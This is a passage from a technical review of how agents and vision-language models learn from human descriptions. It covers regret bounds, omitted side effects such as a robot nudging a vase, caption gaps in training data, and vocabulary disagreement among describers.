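σ_min is 1 when m is 1, 0.44 when m is 0.5, and about 0.07 when m is 0.1. The bound in Theorem 1 is inversely proportional to σ_min, so the number of rounds it takes to fall to a given level grows with the inverse square of σ_min. If the bound accounts for how the robot behaves at the start, it falls to 0.1 after about 120 rounds when m is 1 and after about 21,300 when m is 0.1. The bound is very pessimistic in this case, since under the exact rule the error it limits falls to 0.1 after about 80 rounds when m is 0.1.

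When m is 0, the columns are identical and σ_min is zero. Every mixture of nudging and not nudging then produces the same descriptions, so more data cannot help the agent choose between them.

An agent can also go wrong when the describer's words distinguish between its actions. Suppose the vase sometimes stands too near the edge, so 4 in every 100 requests are to "put the cup on the shelf and nudge the vase". An ideal agent would nudge the vase for those four requests and leave it alone for the other 96. The describer still mentions only one nudge in ten. This makes the describer inconsistent in the theorem's sense, because the ideal agent nudges the vase only when the request is the longer sentence, but the describer uses that sentence after only 10% of nudges.

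Theorem 1 doesn't cover this describer, but the same learning rule shows where the agent ends up. Its behaviour settles once descriptions of its actions mention a nudge as often as requests ask for one, which is 4% of the time. Since the describer mentions only one nudge in ten, the agent must nudge the vase in 40% of its attempts to reach that rate. It does so every time somebody asks, and in 37.5% of its responses to the plain request. If 10% of requests asked for a nudge, the agent would end up nudging the vase in every attempt.

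In this case σ_min is still 0.07, and further training only brings the agent closer to the wrong behaviour. An engineer who saw the robot nudging vases after 20 rounds of training could not tell from that alone whether the robot needed more rounds or a different describer.

### When the describer's own words are the measure of success

In practice, somebody evaluating the robot might notice the vase. The analysis by Misra and colleagues leaves no room for this, because it scores a response by how likely the describer is to give the original request as its description. This probability, P(x|y,s) for a response y to request x in situation s, is a hidden reward, and the regret over T rounds is

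Reg(T) = Σₜ ( max_y P(xₜ|y,sₜ) − P(xₜ|yₜ,sₜ) )

When somebody asks for the cup, the robot earns a reward of 1 if it leaves the vase alone and 1 − m if it nudges the vase, where m is the rate at which describers mention the nudge. A robot that nudges the vase on 1,000 such requests builds up a regret of 100 if m is 0.1, 10 if m is 0.01, and zero if describers never mention the nudge. A side effect therefore reduces the reward by exactly its mention rate, however much harm it does. If describers mentioned a cracked vase and a slightly shifted one equally often, both would reduce the reward by the same amount.

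This measure does have an advantage over how ADEL learns. ADEL reproduces the proportions in its data, so when m is 0.1, its first fit nudges the vase 42% of the time. An agent that maximises the hidden reward would never nudge the vase, because leaving it alone earns 1 and nudging it earns 0.9. But the agent has to discover that difference from descriptions, so it must nudge the vase until somebody mentions it. For a 95% chance of at least one mention, it needs 29 nudges when m is 0.1 and 299 when m is 0.01.

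The ranking can also reverse if describers comment on careful behaviour. Suppose the describer writes "put the cup on the shelf without touching the vase" after 20% of the attempts that spare the vase. The plain sentence then has a probability of 0.8 after a careful attempt and 0.9 after a nudge, so a robot that nudges the vase every time gets the highest reward. Under the rule for repeated training, the odds of a nudge would grow by an eighth in each round, raising the share of attempts with a nudge from 44% to 72% in ten rounds. The comments would still teach the agent how to respond when somebody asks it not to touch the vase, but most people who want a cup moved don't think to ask for that.

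Misra and colleagues considered two other ways to score a response. The first was the logarithm of the describer's probability. They rejected it because the regret would be infinite if the agent gave even one response that the describer would never describe with the requested words. The logarithm would also give an unmentioned nudge the same score as a careful attempt. The second was the probability of the response given the request, which requires an assumption about how common each response should be. They set this aside because such an assumption is hard to satisfy in practice. However, the assumption could record that vases should usually stay where they are, even if no describer ever mentions them.

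#### What it costs to find a small difference in wording

Learning can be very slow, even by the describer's own measure. Misra and colleagues prove a lower bound using worlds with two sentences, where one special response among K favours the first sentence by a margin of √(K/T) and T is the number of rounds. For any algorithm, in at least one such world, there is a probability of at least 1/(4e), or about 9%, that the regret is at least √(KT)/8. The proof requires K to be at least 22 and T at least 434.

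Suppose the robot has 10,000 possible movements and a million rounds to learn from. The describer then uses the first sentence 60% of the time after the special movement and 50% of the time after any other. An agent that never tried the special movement would have a regret of about 50,000. Under the bound, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below 12,500, even with a million descriptions. The two probabilities differ by 0.1, as they do for a nudge and a careful attempt when m is 0.1. The vase is an easier case because the longer sentence never follows a careful attempt, so one mention is enough to tell a nudge from a careful attempt. In the proof, either sentence can follow any movement.

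The way out is to assume that similar responses get similar descriptions. In the *low-rank* condition, the describer's probabilities have the form

P(x|y,s) = f(x) · g(y,s)

where g(y,s) is a list of d numbers that represents the response in its situation, and f(x) is a list of d numbers for the sentence. The probability is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The agent knows g from the start and has to learn f. For the vase, two numbers are enough. One is 1 if the vase stayed put and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 if it moved. The plain sentence then has the list (1, 1 − m) and the longer sentence has (0, m), which together reproduce the table of descriptions. If the same two numbers cover every route the robot's arm could take, one mention of a nudge on one route tells the agent something about all of them.

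The LORIL algorithm relies on this condition and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate f by maximum likelihood from all the descriptions so far.
2. For each possible response, predict the probability that the describer would use the requested sentence.
3. Add a bonus, which is larger for responses whose features have rarely come up, and produce the response with the highest total.
4. Obtain a description of that response and store it.

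The bonus makes the agent optimistic about actions it has seldom tried. In the example, the robot would nudge the vase on purpose until it had enough descriptions to tell whether a nudge changes them. This is an efficient way to learn how describers talk, but it could damage the vase.

Misra and colleagues prove a bound on LORIL's regret that grows with the square roots of d and of the logarithm of the number of candidates for f. The guarantee requires the true f to be among the candidates and g to be correct. They note that the problem becomes substantially harder if the agent must also learn g.

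This last requirement matters for side effects. If g records only where the cup ended up, a nudge and a careful attempt have the same features, so the agent has to predict the same descriptions for both. Even a describer who mentioned every nudge could not teach the agent to avoid nudging. The agent can therefore fail to learn about an effect either because describers don't mention it or because the agent's representation leaves it out.

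In an artificial task that satisfied the low-rank condition, LORIL had 12.3% less regret than the next best method, averaged over three runs. The other methods chose responses at random, always chose the one that looked best, or mixed the two. For the picture-selection task, Misra and colleagues trained g beforehand on unlabelled images. They present the experiments as a demonstration that the method works, and say the tasks were not especially hard to explore. In both tasks they also measured regret by the describer's probabilities, so neither task could have revealed an effect that the describer never mentions.

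### When silence counts as a denial

ADEL stores only the sentences the describer gives. If the describer doesn't mention a nudge, the agent has one fewer example of "nudge the vase". Some other systems would also wrongly record that the vase stayed still, but ADEL doesn't.

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent called IMAGINE that sets its own goals in words. The agent controls a hand in a simple two-dimensional world and can move around, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. Each scene contains three objects. At the end of each episode, a program acting as a caregiver gives the agent sentences that are true of the final scene, such as "grasp red cat". The agent adds any new sentence to its list of known goals.

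The agent also needs examples of failure to learn a *reward function*, a model that judges whether a given scene achieves a given goal. For every known goal that the describer did not mention, the agent stores the scene as an example of that goal not being achieved.

This inference is sound as long as the describer is exhaustive, and by default the program is. It gives every valid description from its repertoire, makes no mistakes and is present in every episode. A person who writes one sentence about a robot is not exhaustive. Applied to the cup and the vase, an omission would turn into a false label in the following way:

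1. The describer mentions a nudge for the first time, and "nudge the vase" becomes a known goal.
2. The robot nudges the vase again. The describer writes only about the cup, and the agent stores the scene as one where nobody nudged the vase.
3. The reward function learns from this label and becomes less likely to recognise a nudge.
4. When the agent trains its policy, it replays old movements and checks them against various goals. Movements that nudged the vase earn no reward for the goal "nudge the vase", so the agent doesn't learn to do it on request.

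If the describer never mentions nudges, "nudge the vase" never becomes a known goal, so it gets no false labels. Mentioning an effect occasionally can therefore be worse than never mentioning it, because after a single mention the agent takes every later omission to mean that the effect didn't happen.

With m at 0.1, nine out of ten scenes with a nudge carry the false label. A reward function that matched these frequencies would put the probability of a nudge in such a scene at 10% and, with a threshold of one half, would never recognise one. IMAGINE softens the effect by making successes a fifth of the training examples for each goal. If the 900 attempts from the beginning were the only data, a scene with a nudge would then carry the correct label 37% of the time, which is still below the threshold. Describers would have to mention more than 58% of nudges for the reward function to recognise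 them.

Rarer effects are mislabeled less often in this calculation. If only one attempt in 20 included a nudge, the other 19 would supply most of the examples of failure, and those labels would be correct. With m still at 0.1, a scene with a nudge would carry the correct label 85% of the time. So in a system that balances its examples like this, false labels do the most damage when the effect is common, which is also when describers are likely to find it too ordinary to mention.

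Even with an exhaustive describer, IMAGINE would not learn to avoid nudging the vase when asked to put the cup on the shelf. Its describer gives separate sentences for separate facts, so after a nudge the agent would receive both "put the cup on the shelf" and "nudge the vase". The plain goal, "put the cup on the shelf", would earn the same reward whether or not the agent nudged the vase. The mention rate m can reduce nudges under the plain request only if mentioning a nudge replaces the plain sentence, as in the cup-and-vase example. If the describer adds a second sentence and the agent stores the two separately, the share of nudges under the plain request stays at 44%, whatever m is.

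#### Experiments with less talkative describers

Colas and colleagues tested agents whose describer was sometimes absent or gave fewer sentences. They measured success on 64 test goals that the describer never mentioned and the agent had to work out from similar sentences. An agent can practise these goals by "imagining" them, which means swapping words between sentences it knows. When the describer was always present and exhaustive, agents succeeded 76% of the time if they imagined goals and 51% if they didn't. The table compares this 51% baseline with the results for agents that imagined goals but had less help from the describer.

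| Describer | Success on the test goals |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive, with a 10% chance of being present | About the same as the baseline |
| Exhaustive, present only for the first 10% of episodes | Significantly above the baseline |
| One true and one negative description per episode | About the same as the baseline |
| One true and one negative description in half of the episodes | About the same as the baseline |

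These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to use human describers, who could not watch every episode, but they are weaker evidence on omissions. Each condition had only five runs, so "about the same" leaves room for a moderate difference. The less talkative describer also gave one explicit negative description, a sentence about something that did not happen. Describers don't normally do this, and it gives the agent a true example of failure that doesn't depend on silence. Most importantly, the conditions vary how much the describer says, but not which kinds of event it tends to skip. A describer who gives half as many sentences about every kind of event still covers them all eventually. The success rate is also an average over many goals, so it could hide the complete loss of one.

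The test goals are closer to a systematic omission, because the describer never mentions them. In one group, the agent has to grow plants, but the describer mentions only that animals can grow. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, while plants need water. When Colas and colleagues first asked the agent to grow a plant, it brought food or water equally often, as it would for an animal. Once it began practising this goal on its own, it brought water more often. Its reward function had linked the word "grow" to a change in an object's size, so it rewarded the agent only when the plant had grown.

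An agent can therefore learn an effect that describers never mention for one kind of thing, as long as they describe it for others. However, the agent mostly failed at goals containing the word "flower", which it had never heard, and it could not imagine such goals either. The result also depended on how the agent perceived the world. Its input was a list of objects, each with its own position, colour and size, and its policy processed each object in the same way. Agents whose policy took in the whole scene at once succeeded on only about 16% of the test goals, and imagining goals did not help them.

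If describers mentioned that the robot had nudged lamps and books, a similar agent might work out what "nudge the vase" means, as long as it had learned the word "vase" from other sentences. But understanding the phrase would not stop it from nudging the vase when somebody asks for the cup, because it would not learn from any of those sentences that people want the vase left alone.

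## Do trained models lack the concepts that people leave unsaid?

The calculations about the cup and the vase assume an agent that fits its data exactly. Models trained on real text show whether omissions still matter without that assumption. Most of this evidence concerns pictures, because people have captioned billions of pictures but described very few robots. We can only infer that it applies to agents, though some experiments with agents have given similar results.

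### What captions leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined the training text of three model families in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. OpenCLIP learns to match pictures with captions, while LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are VLMs that answer questions about pictures. OpenCLIP's captions come from LAION, a collection of pictures from the web with the text web authors attached to them. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo also use text that people or language models wrote for training.

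Kamath and colleagues predicted from Grice's maxims that people writing captions would rarely mention where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what comes before or after the moment in the picture. They searched captions for words such as "left of", "seven", "not" and "before", and checked 100 matches of each type by hand, since a caption like "jeans under $25" contains a preposition but no spatial relation. Only about 0.1% of LAION captions, or around two million, used one of the four spatial phrases they searched for to describe a relation visible in the picture, while the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

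They then tested the models on each type of information. The spatial test has 412 photographs, each showing two household objects, and the model must choose whether one is "on", "under", "left of" or "right of" the other. The counting test has 507 pictures of two to ten objects. In the negation test, the model sees an object and picks the one true caption out of four that say it is "not" something. In the temporal test, the model decides whether a picture shows the time before or after an event. People can answer essentially all of these questions. The table gives each model's score, followed in brackets by the estimated share of its training text that contains that type of information.

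| Test | Chance | OpenCLIP, five sizes | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Molmo 7B-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 25% | 26–31% (0.1%) | 61.7% (4.7%) | 87.6% (2.2%) |
| Counting | 11% | 43–64% (1.7%) | 48.9% (6.0%) | 83.8% (16.8%) |
| Negation | 25% | 12–13% (0.1%) | 28.4% (1.4%) | 41.3% (3.2%) |
| Temporal | 50% | 52–59% (0.2%) | 74.5% (0.6%) | 80.5% (0.3%) |

OpenCLIP scored below chance on negation because the word "not" had almost no effect on it. Three of the four captions negate something that is true of the object, so a model that ignores "not" will tend to choose one of them.

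OpenCLIP had the smallest share of each type of text and did worst on every test except counting, where its larger versions beat LLaVA-1.5. Molmo scored higher than LLaVA-1.5 on the spatial and temporal tests despite having a smaller share of both types of text. Kamath and colleagues point out that Molmo also trained on coordinates marking where objects are, which a word search can't count. This matters for agents because it suggests that a model can learn about space from something other than descriptions. The models also differ in design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of their captions.

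### Whether scale restores the missing skills

To test the effect of scale, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion pictures. Neither larger models nor more data improved spatial or temporal reasoning. Counting improved, but reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation if the fitted trend continued. Negation improved so slightly that the error stayed around 87%. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such trends may not hold at much larger scales.

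Captions from other languages didn't help much either. A version of OpenCLIP also trained on captions translated into English scored lower than the ordinary version on three of the tests, and its counting score fell from 43.4% to 23.3%. Its negation score rose from 11.5% to 15.5%, still below chance. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave out this information. Counting the relevant phrases in the translated captions would test this more directly, because translation may also have changed the captions in other ways.

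Some commercial models did much better. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 97.6% on the spatial test and 97.0% on the temporal test, but only 64.7% on negation. These scores show that the gaps aren't permanent, but not whether the improvement came from scale or from text written to fill the gaps, because companies don't publish their training data.

### Asking people for the missing information

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether different instructions would change what people write. They gave people the same 100 photographs with one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing projects: COCO (a collection of captioned photographs), LLaVA-1.5, and PixMo (which supplied data for Molmo). The fourth explicitly asked for all four types of information. The table shows the share of captions that contained each type.

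| Type of information | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Explicit request for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Counting | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Temporal | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

People gave more information about the number and position of objects when following the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which call for both. They rarely mentioned anything temporal unless instructed to. Adding a 50-word minimum to the COCO instructions roughly doubled the spatial and counting information, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or temporal information. A describer who has to write more about a robot may likewise add detail about the cup without mentioning that the vase stayed still.

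There is less evidence that such captions improve a model. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect enough captions to train one from the start, so they briefly fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 existing examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, to match the share in captions written under their instructions. The model then scored 54.4% on counting, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of training on data with only 6.9% counting. The difference is about 19 questions out of 507, and the extra examples came from a set of counting questions rather than from captions written under the new instructions. The result is encouraging but doesn't show that better instructions to describers would close the gap.

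### What a caption mentions late

Information that is in the text can also have little effect on what a model learns. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's CLIP and related models, which learn by matching pictures with captions. Each training step uses a batch of pictures and their captions, and makes each picture's representation more similar to its own caption's than to the others'. If only one picture in the batch shows giraffes, the word "giraffes" is enough to identify it, and the rest of the caption doesn't help with the matching.

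Most of CLIP's original captions were short and named the prominent objects. Developers have since trained versions on long captions, but those captions usually open with a summary of the picture. Lavoie and colleagues tested one such version, Long-CLIP, by having it find the picture that matched a long caption. Swapping the caption's first and fourth sentences lowered its success rate by 9.7 percentage points, although the information stayed the same. Removing the first sentence, and with it some information, lowered the success rate by 17.1 points.

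Their remedy, DeBias-CLIP, uses the same pictures and captions. Long-CLIP trains on each full caption and, separately, on its opening sentence. DeBias-CLIP replaces the separate opening sentence with a random selection of the later ones, and often puts blank padding in front so that the model also trains on words in later positions. Using all the later sentences, without random selection or padding, was enough to raise success on one set of long captions from 82.7% to 92.6% with the same number of passes through the data. With the full method, swapping the two sentences lowered success by only 3.5 points. *Why Vision-Language Models Are Shortsighted*, an account of this work by the Montreal AI institute Mila, also reports that an image generator using DeBias-CLIP kept more of the details from late in a prompt.

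These tests varied the position of words, so they are stronger evidence of a bias toward early words than of a bias toward prominent objects. They are only indirectly relevant to agents. An agent whose text model has this bias might respond too weakly to the side effect at the end of "put the cup on the shelf and nudge the vase", even if the describer mentioned every nudge. The effect could be small, because one-sentence descriptions are much shorter than the captions in the main tests.

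### When words choose between features

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence from agents. The agents moved around a simulated room and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out among several objects. During training, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the agents could not tell from the reward which of these mattered.

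A program generated short explanations of the objects and of the agent's choices, and the agents learned to predict these explanations alongside the task. One group's explanations mentioned only colour, another's only shape, and a third's only texture. A fourth group had no explanations. In the final test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture. The agents without explanations tended to choose by colour, which was the easiest feature to learn. The other agents chose, more than 85% of the time, by the feature named in their explanations.

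All the agents had seen the same kinds of objects and earned rewards under the same rule, so the explanations determined which feature they relied on. This is good evidence that what people mention can affect an agent's behaviour even when the agent can see everything. But the explanations always named the same feature, and a human describer would be less consistent. Each condition also had only three training runs.

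Another difference is that the agents had to produce the explanations, whereas ADEL's policy takes descriptions as input. When Lampinen and colleagues gave agents the explanations as input instead, they didn't help, probably because the agents could ignore them. Training is more likely to make ADEL's policy use its input, since the description helps it predict which actions to reproduce. The experiment also doesn't show whether an agent trained with explanations only about colour still represented shape internally.

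### Robots asked for something their training sentences never named

A robot can do well on standard tests without relying much on its instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 household tasks, against 47.8% for a similar model that received them. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the model could usually infer the task from the image. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a robot model seemed to follow "move upward" and "move downward" reliably, but when the researchers replaced the accompanying image with an unrelated one, its movements for the two instructions no longer clearly differed.

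Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether VLAs follow instructions about how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. Standard robot data has one sentence per attempt, which usually names only the task. They reran failed attempts by five VLAs with a written correction, the opposite correction, or only a new random seed. For the three general-purpose models, 28.2% of the failed attempts succeeded with a new seed, 12.8% with the right correction and 11.8% with the reversed one. Adding a correction made success less likely than changing only the seed, and reversing the correction made little difference.

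Park and colleagues then changed the training sentences without changing the recorded actions. A language model used existing labels of the robot's movements to write 272,662 sentences about how the robot moved during 43,771 attempts. The researchers tested the retrained models by comparing the robot's movement under each correction with its movement under the opposite correction. The two movements differed in the direction the words specified in about 84% of cases for models retrained with the new sentences, compared with about 53% for models retrained on the original sentences and 50% expected by chance.

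The improvement did not extend to details that the new sentences rarely mentioned. When a request specified which end of the carrot to grasp, the retrained models chose that end in 35.3% of their successful attempts. When it specified which half of a towel to put a spoon on, they complied in 44.4%. Chance was again 50%. Every recorded grasp was on some part of an object, but the sentences mostly described directions of movement and seldom mentioned which part. In a harder task, where the request specified which way to go around an invisible barrier, no successful attempt followed the instruction.

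This experiment comes close to changing the mention rate while keeping the executions fixed. However, each new sentence also described only part of an attempt, and Park and colleagues could not separate the effect of this from the effect of the added detail. They also used only one robot arm, in simulation. Still, we would expect the contrast between directions and object parts if robots learn to respond to the details mentioned in their training sentences.

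Side effects are common even when robots succeed. According to *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), 15 tabletop robot models with success rates above 90% still behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of attempts, for example by disturbing nearby objects or using too much force. These rates don't show the cause, because the recorded actions the robots learned from could have been careless too.

### A missing concept or a missing word

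OpenCLIP learns what a picture contains only from its caption. If captions never require it to tell left from right, nothing else in its training will. An agent trained on descriptions also has its own states and actions to learn from. The robot in the cup-and-vase example learns from attempts of both kinds, so it has to be able to produce both movements, and it may lack only a sentence that selects one of them.

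An agent can therefore fail to follow "nudge the vase" for two reasons. It may not have learned the concept, so nothing inside it distinguishes a nudge from a careful movement, or it may have learned the distinction without linking it to any words. Either way, it responds the same whether or not a request mentions a nudge, so its behaviour doesn't show which has happened.

An agent may see an event without learning anything about it. ADEL's policy only has to reproduce actions, so if the robot withdraws its arm in the same way whether or not the vase has cracked, the policy doesn't need to represent the crack. A model can also lose a distinction in the way it encodes movement. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out that developers design action representations to reproduce physical movement accurately, without checking that they preserve the distinctions that verbs make. Such a distinction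 may depend on only millimetres of movement, as with brushing against a vase and just missing it.

The clearest evidence that a model can have a skill without understanding the words used to request it comes from Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*. They trained the VLA π0.5 on ordinary requests, such as putting a hamburger on a plate. In simulation, it succeeded in 92.77% of attempts when told what to do, but in only 2.60% when told what to avoid, as in "place any food except the chips on the plate".

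The robot already had the necessary skills. When another model rewrote each negative request as a positive one, success rose to 55.70% without any further training of the robot. Li and colleagues then added a few small layers to the part of π0.5 that processes images and language. They trained only those layers, leaving the part that generates actions unchanged. Using existing recordings and no new demonstrations, they taught the model to process a negative request like a positive one that would satisfy it. Success on negative requests rose to 88.45%, almost the same as the 88.60% that π0.5 reached after training on demonstrations of such requests. On a real robot arm, the same method raised success from 12.4% to 88.8%.

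This shows that a robot can have a skill that some requests fail to trigger. However, Li and colleagues trained the new layers on the same kinds of negative request that they tested, so the result doesn't show a general understanding of "except". Each skill also already had a positive name, and linking "any food except the chips" to a known request about a hamburger is probably easier than linking "without touching the vase" to a way of moving that no sentence has ever described.

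#### An experiment to tell them apart

None of these experiments establishes which explanation applies to a side effect that describers leave out. To find out, researchers could train two agents on the same executions, half of which nudge the vase. One agent's describer would always mention the nudge, and the other's never would. A third agent would learn from executions in which the vase never moved, as a baseline for an agent with no experience of nudges. The researchers could then run four tests:

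1. Ask each agent to put the cup on the shelf and nudge the vase.
2. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict from the agent's internal activity whether its current movement will nudge the vase. A probe can pick up some patterns by itself, so they should compare the result with a probe of an untrained network.
3. Alter the agent's internal activity in the direction that the probe associates with nudging, and see whether the robot's movement changes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses this technique to check whether a concept found by a probe affects what a model writes.
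4. Add a few dozen descriptions that mention nudges, and retrain only the part that processes language. Then test the agent with new vases in new positions.

For the agent whose describer never mentioned nudges, the two explanations predict different results:

| Test | Concept not learned | Concept learned but not linked to words |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a nudge | No reliable response | No reliable response |
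| Probe | No better than for an untrained network | Better than for an untrained network |
| Altered internal activity | No consistent change | Nudges become more or less frequent |
| A few new descriptions | Little improvement | Large improvement, including with new vases |

The researchers should record the robot's movements as well as its successes. *Language2Drive* (2026) notes that a self-driving model may distinguish two requests and still be unable to carry out one of them. If the arm moves towards the vase on request but stops short, the robot has linked the word to a movement but needs practice making it.

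## What happens when describers have too few words, or words of their own?

A describer who mentions everything can still mislead an agent by giving several behaviours the same name (merged labels) or one behaviour several names (split labels). We can use the learning rule of Nguyen and colleagues to calculate how each affects an agent. The evidence on how often people merge and split labels comes from experiments in which they named things or labelled videos, not from experiments in which they described robots.

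### One word for several movements

Suppose a robot repeatedly moves a block across a table, pushing it in 60% of attempts and lifting it in the other 40%, and the describer always writes "move the block". An agent that fits these examples exactly will respond to "move the block" by pushing 60% of the time and lifting 40%.

This is fine if the person asking doesn't care how the block gets there. But suppose 60% of the people who say "move the block" want a push and the other 40% want a lift, perhaps because their tables scratch easily. The agent can't tell which movement a person wants, so if it pushes 60% of the time and lifts 40% of the time, it does what they want in 52% of attempts (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It would do better to push every time, which would satisfy 60% of them. More descriptions of the same kind can't help, because both movements have the same column in the table of descriptions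 and σ_min is zero. Misra and colleagues' measure wouldn't reveal the problem, since both movements earn the full reward.

When a label merges different actions, the agent can sometimes tell from the current state which one is meant. ADEL's policy receives both the state and the request, so if the robot lifted blocks only when something stood in the way, the agent could learn to do the same. A merged label does lasting harm when the right choice depends on something only the requester knows.

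The outcome can be worse for robot arms, which choose positions on a continuous scale. A model trained to predict one position by minimising squared error learns the average of its examples. If the gripper stays at table height for a push and rises to 20 cm for a lift, the average height is 8 cm, and the gripper would pass over a 5 cm block without touching it. Many newer robot models avoid this average because they can represent several distinct movements, but they still have to pick one with no information about which the person wanted.

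If the describer writes "lift the block" after only some of the lifts, the agent can learn to lift on request. But the other lifts still count as examples of "move the block", just as unmentioned nudges of the vase counted as examples of the plain request.

### Several words for one movement

Now suppose that describers watch the robot put rubbish in a bin 200 times and use five expressions for it. Suppose also that the agent needs 25 examples to link an expression to the movement reliably. Both the counts and this threshold are invented.

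| Expression | Share | Examples | Descriptions needed for 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Bin | 25% | 50 | 100 |
| Discard | 15% | 30 | 167 |
| Toss | 8% | 16 | 313 |
| Chuck | 2% | 4 | 1,250 |

The agent learns three of the five expressions. It fails on 10% of requests if requesters use the expressions in the same proportions as the describers do, and on 40% if they use all five equally often. A describer who always wrote "throw away" would have needed only 25 descriptions to teach that expression, but the agent would have learned none of the others.

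A split label only delays learning, because each expression still leads to the right movement and the agent would learn all of them with unlimited data. An agent that uses the same parameters for every request can learn how to reach the bin from all 200 attempts, so the movement itself may not suffer, but the agent gets too little practice with the rare words.

### How rarely people choose the same word

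Five expressions may be an underestimate. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987), two people favoured the same term for the same thing less than 20% of the time in all five areas studied. The paper's simulations suggest that failure rates of 80% to 90% are common when a computer system accepts only its designer's favourite word.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Statistical Semantics* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1983), describes one such experiment in detail. The researchers gave 48 secretarial and high school students a text that an author had marked for correction. The students wrote instructions for another typist. The corrections involved five operations (inserting, deleting, replacing, moving and transposing), each applied to units of text ranging from blank spaces to whole paragraphs.

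Two students used the same main verb for the same correction only about 8% of the time. For agreement to be this low, students must use at least roughly a dozen verbs for a typical correction, and more if some verbs are more common than others. When the same student described a second example of the same kind of correction, they repeated the verb 34% of the time. Hiring a single describer would therefore reduce how often the same kind of correction gets different verbs, but would not eliminate the problem.

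The students used many verbs for each operation, but they also used one verb, "change", for all five: 60 times for replacing, 41 for transposing, 30 each for inserting and moving, and 22 for deleting. An agent that learned from these sentences and reproduced their proportions would respond to "change" by replacing text 33% of the time and deleting it 12% of the time. By contrast, the students used "reverse" 27 times across these five operations, always for transposing.

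Expertise may not bring agreement either. When Furnas and colleagues asked people to index 188 recipes, eight cooking teachers used 303 different words, eight intermediate cooks used 220, and eight novices used 252. Experts may have more words to choose from.

These counts included only one word or short phrase from each response. People do much better with whole descriptions. In another experiment, 337 students described common things, such as a lime or a robin, without naming them. Two students' first substantial words matched only 12% of the time, yet when 25 other people read the full descriptions, they guessed the right thing about 80% of the time. Readers who know a language can usually work out what a description refers to even if they would have worded it differently, but an agent that starts with no knowledge of language can't.

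### The verbs that fit one action

Furnas and colleagues let people choose their own words, whereas Wray and Damen (2019), in *Learning Visual Actions Using Multiple Verb-Only Labels*, asked which words people would accept. They chose one clip for each action from three collections of head-mounted camera video, which included kitchen scenes. For each clip, between 30 and 50 people looked at a list of 90 verbs and selected every one that applied. Each verb's score was the share of people who selected it.

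People mostly agreed on which verbs fitted an action best and which didn't fit at all. They disagreed about verbs that described only part of the action, such as "hold" when somebody holds a door handle to open the door. Agreement was highest for "crack". "Move" was one of the verbs people selected most often, but it usually fitted only loosely. An agent may therefore receive a request with a verb that its describers would have accepted but never wrote.

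The same verb also covered different movements. "Open" overlapped with "push" and "pull" for doors, with "turn" for a bottle and with "cut" for a bag. Wray and Damen distinguish *result verbs*, such as "open", which name the state an action brings about, from *manner verbs*, such as "pull", which name how somebody does it. A result verb covers every way of reaching the same result. Since describers tend to report outcomes and leave out ordinary manner, we expect them to often use one verb for different movements, though no experiment with robot describers has tested this.

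Wray and Damen then trained a video model on three kinds of label: the most popular verb, every verb that at least half of the people had selected, and one verb with its object, as in "open door". The table shows how accurately the model predicted each kind of label on new clips.

| Video collection | One verb | Several verbs | Verb and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEOID | 78.1% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
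| CMU | 59.2% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| GTEA+ | 59.2% | 71.9% | 61.2% |

Single-verb labels did worst in every collection. This suggests that limiting each clip to one verb makes the labels harder to learn, but the scoring also favours labels with several verbs. A model that finds two of three verbs gets two thirds of the credit, while a model that misses the only verb gets none. Adding the object helped much less in GTEA+, where people performed the same actions on more kinds of object.

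Two vague verbs can be precise together. Searching for "turn off" and "rotate" returned taps that people twist, while searching for "turn off" and "press" returned taps that they push. If describers wrote both the result and the manner, an agent could tell the two movements apart without any new words.

### What a pretrained encoder can and can't mend

Agents can now start with some knowledge of language. A *pretrained language encoder* is a model trained on large amounts of text that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings usually get similar lists. If a robot's policy receives these numbers, the robot also learns from the 100 examples of "throw away" what to do when somebody says "chuck".

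This can fix a split label under two conditions. First, the encoder must have learned from ordinary text that the expressions mean roughly the same thing, which it won't have done for a family's private name for the recycling bin. Second, training on robot data must preserve that knowledge. A model that sees only a few fixed sentences during robot training may come to rely on their exact wording.

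When describers use the same sentence for a push and a lift, no encoder can tell the two apart, because it produces the same numbers for both. It may represent the words "push" and "lift" quite differently, but no training example connects that difference to the robot's movements. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as a describer who does write "push", or similar tasks where describers used both words.

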